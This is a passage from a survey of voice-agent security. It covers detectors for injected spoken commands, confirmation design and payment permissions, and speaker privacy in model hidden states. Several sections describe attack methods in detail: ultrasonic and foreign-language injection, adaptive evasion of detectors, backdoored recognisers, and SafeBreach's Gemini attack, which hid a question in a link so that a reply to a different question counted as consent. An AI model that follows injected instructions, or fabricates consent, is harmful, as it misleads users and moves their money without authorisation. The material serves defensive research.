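The attacks in *Piggybacking on Perception* place a spoken command over the user's request. Liu and colleagues also built a defence, Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV), which looks for a second speaker. It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice, so it suits a shared device or a new customer.

CADV has three stages.

1. A separation model splits the incoming sound into a main stream and a second stream. If the second is too quiet compared with the first, CADV ignores it.
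2. Another model converts each stream into a vector representing the voice. Low cosine similarity suggests two speakers. The threshold depends on how loud the second stream is, because quiet speech gives a less reliable vector.
3. A recogniser transcribes the second stream, and CADV discards very short transcripts and sounds such as laughter.

It blocks the input only if the second stream passes all three tests:

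block = loud enough AND different voice AND meaningful words.

A second person could pass the last test without giving the agent a command, for example by saying "I'll have the soup" at the next table. A stricter test would have to determine whom the person was addressing.

Liu and colleagues report detection rates of up to 96%, depending on the attack. The table shows average success rates for some of the attacks across 11 agents, with and without CADV.

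| Injected command | Success without CADV | Success with CADV |
|---|---|---|
| Near the upper limit of hearing | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Ultrasonic (DolphinAttack) | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| Distorted into pulses | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Speeded up | 42.3% | 20.4% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |

The average success rate across all ten attacks fell from 49% to 14%. On Qwen3-Omni-Flash, CADV also worked better than two defences that used prompt instructions. But about a third of the ultrasonic attacks and more than a quarter of the foreign-language ones still succeeded, so CADV would not be safe as the only barrier before a payment.

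To measure false alarms, Liu and colleagues combined harmless requests with background recordings from six places.

| Background | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|
| Station | 0 of 200 (0%) |
| Street traffic | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Bus | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Park | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
| Cafeteria | 28 of 200 (14%) |
| Office meeting | 70 of 200 (35%) |

CADV rarely mistook traffic or machinery for an attack, but it often blocked requests when other people were talking. This is a serious limitation because crowded rooms are also where an attacker could most easily speak unnoticed. If each request in the cafeteria had an independent 14% chance of a false alarm, a user who made ten requests would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm.

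Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CADV is less reliable if the attacker replays or clones the user's voice, because the second test checks for different speakers. CADV also isn't designed for attacks such as AudioHijack, which can hide an instruction in a recording with only one voice or none.

### Defences tested against AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues tested several defences against AudioHijack. Some examine the model's reply or internal calculations. These run after the model has processed the sound, but they could still run before a tool call takes effect.

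| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Gives the model examples of normal and hijacked replies | Attack success fell by less than 7 points for most goals |
| Self-check | Asks the model whether its reply matches the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks, with 4% false alarms |
| Masking | Hides part of the audio and measures how much the model's predictions change | EER of 21–36% |
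| WaveGuard | Alters the sound and measures how much the model's predictions change | Little better than guessing |
| Attention test | Measures how much the reply depends on the recording compared with the user's request | Caught 93% of attacks |

The self-check almost always missed attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim it couldn't hear, perhaps because both can be reasonable replies. It was better at detecting openly malicious replies.

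Chen and colleagues had to adapt WaveGuard because an audio-native model may not produce a transcript to compare. They used changes in the model's predictions instead, but these were unstable. They also suggest that processing the sound failed to remove AudioHijack's echo-like changes.

The attention test worked best because AudioHijack works by drawing the model's attention away from the user's request. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise this shift. The test requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that uses a model through another firm's online service probably couldn't run it itself.

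### Attackers who adapt

Lan and colleagues distinguish non-adaptive attackers, who know nothing about a defence, from adaptive ones, who know how it works and adjust their attacks. They say a usable defence must at least resist non-adaptive attackers.

Chen and colleagues tried their attention test against an attacker who knew about it and made the altered recording draw the model's attention less strongly. The attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points, but the share of attacks that the test caught fell from 93% to 69%.

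Attackers can also adapt fake voices to evade detection. The ASVspoof 5 collection contains attacks from 32 algorithms, which contributors optimised to varying degrees against stand-in detectors (Wang, 2026). One method, Malafide, adds a distortion designed to mislead fake-speech detectors, while another, Malacopula, targets speaker verification. Among entrants who could train only on the competition's data, Malafide made one set of cloned voices substantially harder to detect. Large pretrained models reduced the difference, but adversarial attacks generally remained harder to detect than other fakes.

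*Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes one part of a 2026 contest in which teams had to imitate 16 people and were scored on both sound quality and success in evading detectors. Real attackers have a similar incentive and can keep trying different synthesisers until one works. A detector's average error rate across many synthesisers may therefore understate the risk from an attacker who can choose the one that evades it best.

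### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one turn in 10,000 is under attack, and a detector catches 96% of attacks but also flags 4% of normal turns. These figures are hypothetical, though 96% is CADV's best reported detection rate and 4% lies between its false alarm rates in a park and a cafeteria.

| | Turns | Flagged | Not flagged |
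|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 39,996 | 959,904 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 40,092 | 959,908 |

The probability that a flagged turn is really an attack is

96 / 40,092 ≈ 0.24%,

or about one in 418. The flag is still useful evidence, because it makes an attack 24 times as likely as before. But an agent that refused every flagged request would turn away about 417 legitimate ones for each attack it stopped. For half of its alarms to be real, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01%.

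The same problem affects the attention test. Chen and colleagues report that 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. If they evaluated it on equal numbers of attacked and normal recordings, its false alarm rate was about 1.9%. If one turn in 10,000 were an attack, only about 0.5% of the turns it flagged would be attacks.

A company can improve these odds by checking only the turns that matter. Suppose that 20,000 of the million turns ask for a payment and that all 100 attacks are among them. The original detector would produce 96 true alarms and 796 false ones, so about one alarm in nine would be real. However, any attacks on other turns, such as one that changes a saved payee before a later payment, would go unchecked.

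A second detector with the same error rates would also help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Of the 40,092 turns the first detector flagged, the second would flag about 92 attacks and 1,600 normal turns, so about 5% of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, the improvement would probably be smaller, because a noisy café or poor telephone line might cause both detectors to fail.

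For these reasons, a flag should usually prompt another check instead of an automatic refusal. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user whether they made the request. Passing every flag to staff would be expensive, and people are unreliable judges of fake speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), listeners detected only 61% to 66% of fakes from the most convincing kinds of synthesiser.

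### Who pays for a false alarm

A company chooses the threshold, but its customers bear much of the cost of false alarms, because they have to repeat requests, answer extra questions or wait for a person. The company may notice fraud losses more readily than the time its customers lose. ASVspoof 5 made this trade-off explicit by ranking stand-alone detectors by

cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fake speech accepted).

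The weight of 1.9 depends on how common fakes are and on the cost of each kind of mistake:

weight = (cost of a false alarm × share of genuine speech) / (cost of a missed fake × share of fake speech).

If one turn in 10,000 were fake and both mistakes were equally harmful, the weight would be 9,999. At that rate of fakes, a weight of 1.9 would be appropriate only if a missed fake were about 5,300 times as harmful as a false alarm. That ratio might be reasonable for a large transfer, but not for a request to hear an account balance.

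False alarms also affect some people more than others. CADV would rarely interrupt someone who lives alone, but it could repeatedly block someone in a busy household or an open-plan office. Even a synthetic speech detector that worked correctly would flag requests from a person who can't speak and uses a speech synthesiser.

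## Confirmation and limits on what speech can authorise

When speech recognition is uncertain, a voice agent can ask the caller to confirm the request. This corrects many honest mistakes, but an attacker who can influence the question or the answer can make the agent record consent that was never given. A bank therefore also needs software limits on what speech can authorise, and nothing in the conversation should be able to change them.

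### Ways to confirm a value

Jurafsky and Martin distinguish two kinds of confirmation. In explicit confirmation, the agent states what it has understood and asks whether it is right, as in "Fifteen pounds to Leicester Gym. Is that correct?" In implicit confirmation, it mentions the value while asking its next question, as in "Which account should the fifteen pounds come from?" Explicit confirmation lets the caller correct a mistake by saying "no", but it takes longer and can feel awkward. Implicit confirmation saves a turn, but the caller has to notice a wrong amount and correct it after the agent has moved on.

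A read-back repeats a captured value so that the user can confirm or correct it. It works only if the user can hear the difference between the right value and the wrong one. On a poor line, a synthesiser's "fifteen" may sound like "fifty", especially to someone expecting "fifty". Reading out the digits, "one five", avoids this.

Spelling can help in the same way with names, if the recogniser gets the letters right and the agent then uses them. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) describes a case in which a user spelled out "Dunzo" letter by letter and the system still produced "Zoe". In another case from the same paper, a series of questions about doubtful words reduced the word error rate (WER) of a long financial statement from 41.0% to 2.4%.

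Jurafsky and Martin say that corrections are harder to recognise than ordinary speech because frustrated people speak more loudly, stretch their words or exaggerate their pitch. A caller's "No, *fifty*" may therefore be harder to recognise than the original answer. The same changes can help a system detect that the caller is correcting it.

Many systems use the recogniser's confidence to decide how to confirm. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three increasing thresholds, α, β and γ.

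| Confidence | What the system does | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Below α | Rejects the utterance | Asks the caller to repeat the request |
| From α to β | Confirms explicitly | Asks whether fifteen pounds is correct |
| From β to γ | Confirms implicitly | Mentions fifteen pounds while asking which account to use |
| γ or above | Doesn't confirm | Sends fifteen pounds |

A confidence score for the whole sentence can hide low confidence in one word. If the recogniser gives five words a confidence of 0.99 and the amount 0.55, the average is still about 0.92. An attacker can also exploit the top tier, because a manipulated sound that gives "fifteen" a confidence of 0.99 may stop the agent from asking for confirmation. The same thresholds also apply to a request for a song and a request for a payment, despite the difference in stakes.

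### When a question is worth its cost

A better rule compares the risk of acting with the cost of asking. Let p be the probability that the captured value is wrong, L the loss if the agent acts on a wrong value, and c the cost of asking, which includes the caller's time and the chance that they give up. The agent should ask when

p × L > c.

With a 5% chance of error, a loss of 500 and an asking cost of 5, the expected loss is

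0.05 × 500 = 25.

If there is a 5% chance of an error that would lose 500, acting without asking has an expected loss of 25. This is five times the loss of 5 from asking, so the agent should ask. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of that error is above 5 / 500 = 1%, or, if the chance stays at 5%, whenever the error would lose more than 5 / 0.05 = 100.

The rule can also lead an agent to accept a mistake. Suppose these figures are in pounds and the only harm from sending £15 instead of £50 is the £35 shortfall. The expected loss is 0.05 × 35 = £1.75, so the agent wouldn't ask, and the gym would get the wrong amount. A late fee or a cancelled membership would raise L and might change the result.

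*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) uses a more general form of this reasoning. Its system chooses the confirmation method with the highest expected utility, then works out which piece of information would most improve its decision and asks about that. In the payment example, the payee has already matched the bank's list, so the chance that it is wrong might be only 0.5%. If either error would lose 500, the expected loss is 2.5 for the payee and 25 for the amount, so the agent should ask only about the amount.

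The drawbacks of asking for confirmation vary between people and systems. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a design guide for voice applications, warns that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of a call, and recommends confirming related items together. However, *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011), which describes a system that learned from experience when to confirm, notes that some users like frequent confirmation because it reassures them. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* describes TOOT, which let users switch between explicit, implicit and no confirmation during a call. Confirmation may also become less effective with repeated use, since someone who has approved twenty correct payments may approve the next one without listening.

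Attackers mainly interfere with p, the estimated probability of error. If a crafted sound leads the system to estimate p at 0.5%, the expected loss appears to be only 2.5, so the agent doesn't ask for confirmation even though the recognised value is certainly wrong. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum for p. With a minimum of 2%, the agent would ask whenever the possible loss exceeded 5 / 0.02 = 250, whatever the recogniser's confidence score.

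### How well agents confirm exact values

These calculations assume that asking a question fixes the error, but with current voice agents it often doesn't. *Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) measured how well agents collect exact values. Its benchmark, τ-Elicitation, came out in September 2026 and has 200 tasks. In each one, the agent calls a customer about a missing entry in a record, such as an email address or a date, and must store the answer with no wrong characters.

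The study tested four voice configurations with two sets of instructions. One set suggested checking letter by letter when unsure but left the decision to the agent. The other required the agent to ask for the value, have it spelled or read it back, correct any mistakes and get confirmation before submitting it. Each configuration attempted every task under ordinary conditions, in heavy noise, and with interruptions and hesitant speech. The table counts a task as a success only if the agent got it right all three times.

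| Configuration | Success, agent decides | Success, prescribed protocol | First value wrong | Checked errors that ended correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | 15% | 46% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-Realtime-2, highest reasoning | 20% | 39% | 69% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 14% | 37% | 65% | 37% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 41% | 54% | 42% | 24% |

The protocol helped every configuration but added 21 to 28 seconds per call. A matched agent that received the caller's words as text passed all 200 tasks, so the voice agents had difficulty with hearing the values and repairing mistakes, not with understanding the task.

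The agents could partly tell when they were wrong. GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest reasoning setting checked 66% of its wrong values and 50% of its right ones, but most of its errors remained. Of every 100 values, it initially got 69 wrong, checked about 46 of those, and corrected only about 12 of the ones it checked. Ray and Barres report that agents often repeated the mistake more confidently or invented a replacement.

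Using both read-back and spelling seemed to work better than either alone. Agents recovered from 35% of errors when they used both, 26% with read-back only, 24% with spelling only and 10% with neither. The agents chose when to use each method, so these differences may partly reflect which values they checked.

The agents put more effort into rare and difficult values, but not into the voices they understood worst. Success rates for the best and worst of the five synthetic caller voices differed by 15 to 28 percentage points, depending on the system. An agent that asks for confirmation only when its confidence is low could therefore serve some callers much worse than others.

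Errors also build up as a call collects more details. When agents had to collect three values, they got each one right about 75% of the time, but all three right in only 53% of calls. Checking each value before moving on, and retrying the wrong ones, raised success on calls with several values from 64% to 82%. A bank could check an account number or a saved payee against its own records, but it has no independent record of how much the caller wants to send.

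τ-Elicitation includes ten kinds of value, but not amounts of money. Dates were the easiest, with 60% correct in all three conditions when the agent decided how to check, and names of medicines were the hardest, at 2%. Amounts are probably closer to dates in difficulty, since they use a small set of familiar words.

Real callers may be harder to serve than the simulated ones, who spell accurately, correct a faulty read-back and, like those in τ-Voice, can't mishear the agent. The benchmark also includes no impostors or hostile audio, so it doesn't test confirmation under attack.

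The low repair rates change the cost rule. If asking prevents only a share r of the losses, the agent should ask when

p × r × L > c.

With the original figures and the repair rates in the table, the expected saving is between 25 × 0.24 = 6 and 25 × 0.37 ≈ 9, so asking is still worth its cost of 5, but only just. The saving would be larger if the agent stopped and passed the call to a person when it couldn't settle a value, because an abandoned payment loses much less than a wrong one.

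### A "yes" to a question nobody heard

Confirmation also depends on the caller hearing the question. In *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), Or Yair, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, describes a way he found around confirmation in Google's Gemini voice assistant on Android phones.

Gemini asks users to approve certain risky actions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives the example of deleting a calendar event, and presents confirmation as one of several layers of defence. Yair's attack started with an ordinary message from an app such as WhatsApp or Slack. When a user asked Gemini to read out their notifications, Gemini could treat text in the message as an instruction.

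At first, this wasn't enough to control other software. Yair tried to make Gemini open a smart window the next time the user said "yes" or "thanks", and it refused every time. But it did open the window if it had first asked the user about it and the user had said "yes". From this, he inferred that a security check compared the user's reply with the assistant's last output:

approve = the last output asked about the action AND the user said "yes".

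The check didn't verify that the user had heard Gemini's last output. Gemini didn't read aloud the URLs behind clickable text, so the hostile message made it hide the question about opening the window in a link and ask a harmless question aloud. The user answered the harmless question, and the check accepted the answer as permission to open the window. In another version, Gemini asked about the window in a language the user didn't understand, then asked a harmless question in English.

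Voice made the attack easier because Gemini turns on the microphone after asking a question, which prompts the user to reply, and because a driver may never look at the text on the screen. False consent also let Yair use functions that his earlier attacks hadn't reached. He made Gemini save a false name in its long-term memory and schedule a daily task to read the user's recent messages.

SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. According to SafeBreach, Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its content classifier, which looks for hostile text, had stopped the attacks. The fix was on Google's servers, and there is no evidence that anyone used the technique against real users, according to The Hacker News (2026). SafeBreach published demonstrations but no success rates for the hidden question, so it is unclear how reliably the attack worked.

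A classifier has to recognise each new hostile message. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, a general account of Google's defences, that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. A more direct remedy would be to link each "yes" to the sound the device actually played. Fixed software, not the language model, could word the question, play all of it in the user's language, and reject the answer if the assistant had said anything else between the question and the answer.

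The same weakness could affect a bank's telephone agent. Suppose a caller asks about recent payments, and the agent reads a reference that a stranger attached to one of them. Hidden text in the reference might lead the agent to ask about a new transfer in text that the synthesiser skips. A caller on an ordinary telephone has no screen that would show the question.

### When the same recogniser hears the answer

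A caller can hear the question correctly and answer it correctly, and the system can still record the wrong answer. The probability that an error gets past a confirmation is

P(first value wrong) × P(answer misheard, given that the first value is wrong).

With an uncompromised recogniser, these probabilities might be 5% and 2%, which gives 0.1%, or one payment in a thousand. But a compromised recogniser transcribes both turns. If a backdoor can reverse a speaker's meaning, it might also turn "No, don't send it" into approval, as Krčo and colleagues' results suggest. The second probability could then be close to 1, and the confirmation question would add almost no protection, even if the caller had passed a voice check.

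The language model can also ask the caller to confirm one action and then perform another. It might read back "fifty pounds" and submit a request for fifteen, much as some agents in VAmoS Bench reported actions that their tool calls contradicted. Software could prevent this by generating the read-back from the pending payment request. If the request changed after the caller approved it, the software would have to discard the approval and ask again.

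### Permissions that the agent cannot skip

Telling a language model to ask for confirmation before paying doesn't guarantee that it will. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes voluntary compliance, in which the agent decides whether to call a policy check, from enforced compliance, in which no action can run without passing the check. Only enforced compliance still works when an attack has misled the agent.

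*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a policy of this kind as stating which actions a platform permits, under what conditions and with what values. For the payment service, it might be

allow = caller identified AND payee saved AND amount within the cap AND approval matches the request.

The table shows how different limits would affect the misheard payment and an added request like the one the tampered recogniser inserted. Leicester Gym is assumed to be a saved payee.

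| Limit | £15 recorded instead of £50 | Added request to send £5,000 to a stranger | Cost to a caller without a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved payees only | No effect | Blocks it | Needs another way to add a payee |
| Daily cap of £200 | No effect | Blocks it | Needs another way to make a large payment |
| Approval on a screen | Displays the wrong amount | Displays the stranger's name | Can't approve the payment |
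| Amount entered on a keypad | Records "5" and "0" directly | Prompts the caller for an amount they didn't expect to enter | Small, if they can press the keys |
| One-hour delay with a notice | Gives time to cancel | Gives time to cancel | Needs the notice by voice |

A permission check is only as reliable as the information it uses. In VAmoS Energy, the code of each account tool uses the account that the caller has verified, not one that the model supplies. By contrast, *μ-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents shared by several users, describes tool frameworks that rely on the agent to identify who made a request, without checking the speaker. When the test stopped counting tasks completed through unauthorised tool calls, success rates for four agents fell by 11 to 24 percentage points, including a drop from 50% to 26% for Seeduplex 3.0.

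Permissions should also cover what an agent can read. *Aegis* (2026) models two arrangements for voice agents in banks and other services. In one, the agent reads customers' records directly, and in the other, it queries an intermediate layer and sees only the results. With the second arrangement, a bank's agent could check whether a postal code matches without seeing the one on record, so a misled agent would have less to reveal.

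### Treating the transcript as untrusted

In *Sapien* (2026), an agent's permissions come from the user's request, which the system trusts. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the request and writes a policy for that task alone. Software then checks every tool call against the policy and returns any refusal to the agent, which can try something else without interrupting the user.

This design would have a problem in a voice agent because the request is itself a recogniser's output. If the transcript contains "fifteen", the policy will allow a payment of fifteen pounds, whatever the user actually said. If the transcript includes a stranger's words or a sentence added by a backdoor, the policy may allow those too. *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Yair told Dark Reading that "all external input is a potential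 instruction". For a voice agent, that input includes the transcript of its own user's speech.

Legitimate requests arrive through the transcript, so the agent can't ignore it. A bank could let a transcript propose an action but never change the rules for authorising that action. For example, "Send fifty pounds to Leicester Gym" could fill the slots of a payment request, but "I've already passed the identity check" or "Raise my limit" would have no effect on the identity check or the limit.

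The bank could also link each slot to the recording that supplied its value, so that staff could listen to "fifteen" in a dispute. Xu and colleagues recommend separate policies and audit records for authorisation, tool calls and writing to memory. Memory needs its own policy because a stored falsehood, such as the false name in Gemini's memory, can affect later requests that nobody has tampered with.

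### Spending caps

A cap limits the damage from errors and attacks that the bank fails to detect. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) gives an example of a hard rule that sends any payment above a threshold for further review. A hard rule applies automatically, whereas a soft rule lets a language model judge the context.

The cap has to apply to the total as well as to each payment. If the only limit were £100 per payment, an attacker who kept control of the agent could send £5,000 in 50 payments. A daily limit of £200 would restrict them to two £100 payments a day.

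Caps also reduce the need for questions. In the earlier calculation, a cap of 100 would reduce the expected loss from 25 to 0.05 × 100 = 5, which equals the cost of asking. A customer could therefore make small payments with few interruptions and accept stricter checks on larger ones.

A cap doesn't catch an amount that is too low. The bank could compare the request with the caller's previous payments and ask about an unusual amount. If the caller had paid the gym £50 every month for a year, £15 would stand out. This check wouldn't help with a first payment or with one whose amount normally varies.

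### Approval on a screen, a second device or a keypad

A second channel lets the caller see or enter a value without relying on the recogniser. The bank could send "£15.00 to Leicester Gym" to the caller's phone and wait for a tap. A person is much less likely to confuse 15 with 50 in writing than in speech, and the tampered recogniser cannot control the display or the tap. The payment service should send the details directly, because a misled language model might send a false description.

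*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes software that looks for sensitive tools in the code an agent has written and waits for approval before running them. A developer can configure it to approve automatically, which removes the protection.

Such a gate is much easier to test than the person's judgement. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a gate for robots blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and without the gate every such request went ahead. The researchers generated the approvals at random, so the result shows that the gate followed its approval signal, but not how often a person would spot a wrong request. A caller who approves payments out of habit could tap to approve £15 without reading the amount.

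People who are blind, driving or calling from a landline may be unable to approve a request on a screen. A screen reader can make phone approval accessible to many blind users, but others would need help from someone they may not want to involve in their finances.

A telephone keypad is a useful alternative to speech. *Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (2026) describes an agent that first checks whether the caller's number belongs to a customer. Before critical tasks, such as activating a card, it also requires a PIN, which the caller can type on the keypad or say aloud. Typing is safer because people nearby can overhear a spoken PIN, which also passes through the recogniser.

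A PIN shows that the caller knows a secret but doesn't confirm the amount. In the payment example, the correct PIN would authorise £15 instead of £50. If the agent instead asked the caller to type the amount, pressing 5 and then 0 would confirm that it was £50. The caller would still need to hear the payee's name, since the amount doesn't identify who receives the money.

Someone who can't see a screen or press keys reliably has fewer options. The bank could call back using a different recogniser, or connect them to a member of staff. If the only alternative is a longer spoken confirmation, it may burden the people whose speech the system already recognises badly. Xu and colleagues cite evidence of racial disparities in speech recognition, and the differences between caller voices in τ-Elicitation suggest a similar problem. Banks should measure how often different groups fail these checks,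 and offer an alternative that doesn't require callers to keep repeating themselves to the same recogniser.

### Delay and reversal

A delay gives the customer another chance to catch a mistake. The bank could hold a payment for an hour, send the details through a separate channel and let the customer cancel. In a hypothetical case where customers cancelled 60% of wrong payments in time, an expected loss of 25 would fall to 10. The actual percentage would depend on whether customers received and understood the notice. A customer who can't read a text message would need an automated call, with the option to cancel by voice or keypad.

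For small payments to a familiar payee, it may be enough to correct an error afterwards. If the gym receives £15 instead of £50, the caller can send another £35. Money sent to a thief is much harder to recover, so the bank has to delay the payment before the money leaves. It could delay only payments to new payees or for unusual amounts, and let regular payments through immediately.

Reversing a payment also depends on someone noticing the error, so after paying, the agent should state the amount from the payment service's record instead of just announcing success. A caller who hears "one five pounds sent to Leicester Gym" can still object before the call ends.

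Some actions can't be usefully reversed. In SafeBreach's demonstrations, the user could close the window again but couldn't take back video the phone had already streamed to strangers. A delay also makes little sense when someone asks to unlock their front door. Xu and colleagues describe a robot system, MIRA, that commits to only a short stretch of movement at a time and leaves the rest open to change. A voice agent could similarly prepare a payment while the caller is still speaking, but send it only after they have finished and the request includes any correction.

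## Voice identity, accidental recording and stored speech

If a bank keeps the recording used to fill each slot, it can settle a dispute over whether the caller said "fifty" or "fifteen". But the bank then also stores the customer's voice and anything else the microphone picked up.

### What speech reveals

Suppose a caller asks the bank's agent to pay a physiotherapy clinic. The words reveal the payment and suggest an injury. The sound can reveal who is speaking, even if the caller gives no name, because it resembles other recordings of the same person. It may also reveal details the caller never mentioned, such as accent, mood or approximate age.

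Protecting one of these doesn't necessarily protect the others. Deleting the audio removes the voice but leaves the clinic's name in the transcript, and disguising the voice doesn't change the words.

| Where the data is | What was said | Who said it | Traits of the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Every word, including other people's | The voice itself | Accent, emotion, age and perhaps health |
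| Transcript | The words as the recogniser wrote them | Names and account details | Whatever the words imply, plus some traces of accent |
| Dialogue state | The slot values, such as the clinic | The account that the caller verified | Whatever the values imply |
| Logs | Copies of any of these, with times | An account or device identifier | Habits that show up over many requests |
| Model memory | Saved facts and the conversation so far | In audio-native models, traces of the voice | Possibly the same traits as the audio |

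A transcript can contain traces of an accent because recognisers make different mistakes with different speakers. In the skill squatting study, Alexa wrote "pow" for "pal" 65.9% of the time for speakers from the Midland region of the United States and 37.7% of the time for speakers overall. Seeing this mistake therefore makes it

0.659 / 0.377 ≈ 1.75

times as likely as before that the speaker comes from the Midland region. One such error is weak evidence, but a long transcript may contain many.

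Audio-native models can also detect emotion. Otherwise, an emotional tone could not have triggered the backdoors that Lin and colleagues planted. There is less evidence on how accurately a deployed voice agent could infer traits such as health, and a wrong inference could harm a caller as much as a correct one.

### Recognising a speaker from a model's internal state

As a full-duplex model listens, each of its layers converts the incoming sound into lists of numbers called hidden states. In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (March 2026), Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues tested whether someone with access to these numbers could recognise the speaker. They studied Moshi and their modified version of SALM-Duplex.

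They fed each model audiobook recordings and collected the hidden states. They then trained a speaker verification network on these states instead of the usual audio. Using recordings not used in training, they tested whether this network, acting as the attacker, could detect whether two sets of hidden states came from the same person.

The main measure was the equal error rate (EER). A high EER is better here because the attacker struggles to tell people apart, whereas a bank that verifies its customers' voices wants a low one. The researchers also measured linkability, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an attacker can more easily connect speech from the same person.

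| Model | What the encoder learned to do | EER | Linkability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Preserve sound well enough to rebuild it | 6.4% | 0.90 |
| SALM-Duplex, altered | Preserve sound well enough to rebuild it | 11.2% | 0.79 |
| SALM-Duplex, original design | Recognise words | 28.5% | 0.29 |

The difference probably arises because an encoder trained to rebuild recordings must keep the qualities that distinguish one voice from another, whereas training for recognition encourages an encoder to discard them. However, the reconstruction encoder also produced discrete tokens while the recognition encoder produced continuous vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

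Training for speech recognition removes only some of the speaker's identity. An EER of 28.5% is far from the 50% of random guessing, and Krčo and colleagues could almost always pick out their target from a recogniser's encoder. In both versions of SALM-Duplex, later layers revealed less about the speaker than earlier ones. With the recognition encoder, EER rose from 24.6% at the first layer to 32.1% at the last. Moshi's EER stayed between 5.6% and 7.3% at all three layers tested.

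Linkability rose sharply over the first few turns of a conversation with Moshi and the altered SALM-Duplex, because each turn gives the attacker more evidence. Suppose an attacker can judge from a single turn whether the speaker is a particular person with 70% accuracy. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over three turns would be right 78% of the time, and one over nine turns 90%. Real errors are less independent, since the same cold or poor microphone can affect every turn, but long conversations still protect a speaker less than short ones.

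The results may understate the leak, since Kuzmin and colleagues note that more sophisticated attackers have achieved lower error rates in other tests. But clear audiobook readings may be easier to match than hurried telephone calls.

### Why a leak in hidden states is not a breach

Hidden states normally stay inside the software that runs the model. An attacker would need to obtain them and have something to compare them with, such as hidden states from a known person's speech. Kuzmin and colleagues gave their attacker both. They did not extract hidden states from a working service or recover a speaker's identity from the model's replies.

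Even with access, an EER of 6.4% doesn't mean that an attacker could name any caller. The test compares two samples at a time. If an attacker compared one caller with 1,000 known people, including the caller, the expected number of false matches would be

999 × 0.064 ≈ 64.

The attacker would have a much shorter list of suspects but would not know which of them was the caller. Checking whether a caller was one particular person, such as a journalist's suspected source, would be easier.

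Someone who can read a provider's hidden states may well have access to the original audio too, which reveals more. The hidden states add the most risk when they are kept longer than the audio or sent somewhere the audio is not. For example, a company might delete its recordings but save the hidden states so that a conversation can resume later. It could reduce this risk by clearing them at the end of each call.

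Kuzmin and colleagues argue that, under the EU's data protection law and similar rules, retaining identifiable speaker information is a compliance risk even if nobody exploits it. This gives companies a reason to audit what their models retain, but the experiment doesn't show that any company has broken the law.

### Disguising the voice as it arrives

The same study tested two ways to anonymise speech during a conversation, both based on a system called Stream-Voice-Anon. One converts the incoming speech to another voice and passes it to the unchanged dialogue model. This works with existing models, but the software has to synthesise speech that the model immediately re-encodes.

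The other design replaces the model's encoder with the anonymiser's own and passes the disguised representation straight to the language model. It avoids the extra synthesis, but the developer has to retrain the dialogue model to work with the new encoder. Kuzmin and colleagues tried it only on SALM-Duplex.

| Model and anonymiser | EER | Linkability | Reply similarity | Delay before reply | Turns taken successfully |
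|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, none | 6.4% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 s | 85% |
| Moshi, new sound | 36.9% | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.72 s | 72% |
| SALM-Duplex with recognition encoder, none | 28.5% | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.68 s | 97% |
| SALM-Duplex with recognition encoder, new sound | 34.6% | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.80 s | 94% |
| SALM-Duplex with replaced encoder, disguise off | 11.2% | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.44 s | 85% |
| SALM-Duplex with replaced encoder, disguise on | 41.0% | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.50 s | 68% |

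Reply similarity is an automatic score for how close the model's written replies are in meaning to reference answers. In the table, replacing the encoder appears to give the best privacy, but its advantage depends on the measure. Its EER was 6.4 percentage points higher than that of the original SALM-Duplex with disguised sound, but linkability was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.24.

Replacing the encoder also reduced reply quality much more than disguising the sound did. For written replies, similarity fell from 0.59 with the original SALM-Duplex to 0.39, compared with 0.55 for disguising the sound. Most of the drop to 0.39 came from changing the encoder, before the disguise was switched on. For spoken replies, which the researchers transcribed before scoring, replacing the encoder lowered similarity from 0.50 to 0.20.

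With anonymisation, the delay before a reply stayed at or below 0.8 seconds, but the system needed much more computation. On one graphics processor, the original SALM-Duplex processed speech 263 times as fast as real time, and adding anonymisation reduced this to 1.7 times. That is fast enough for a live conversation, but a company serving thousands of callers might need far more hardware.

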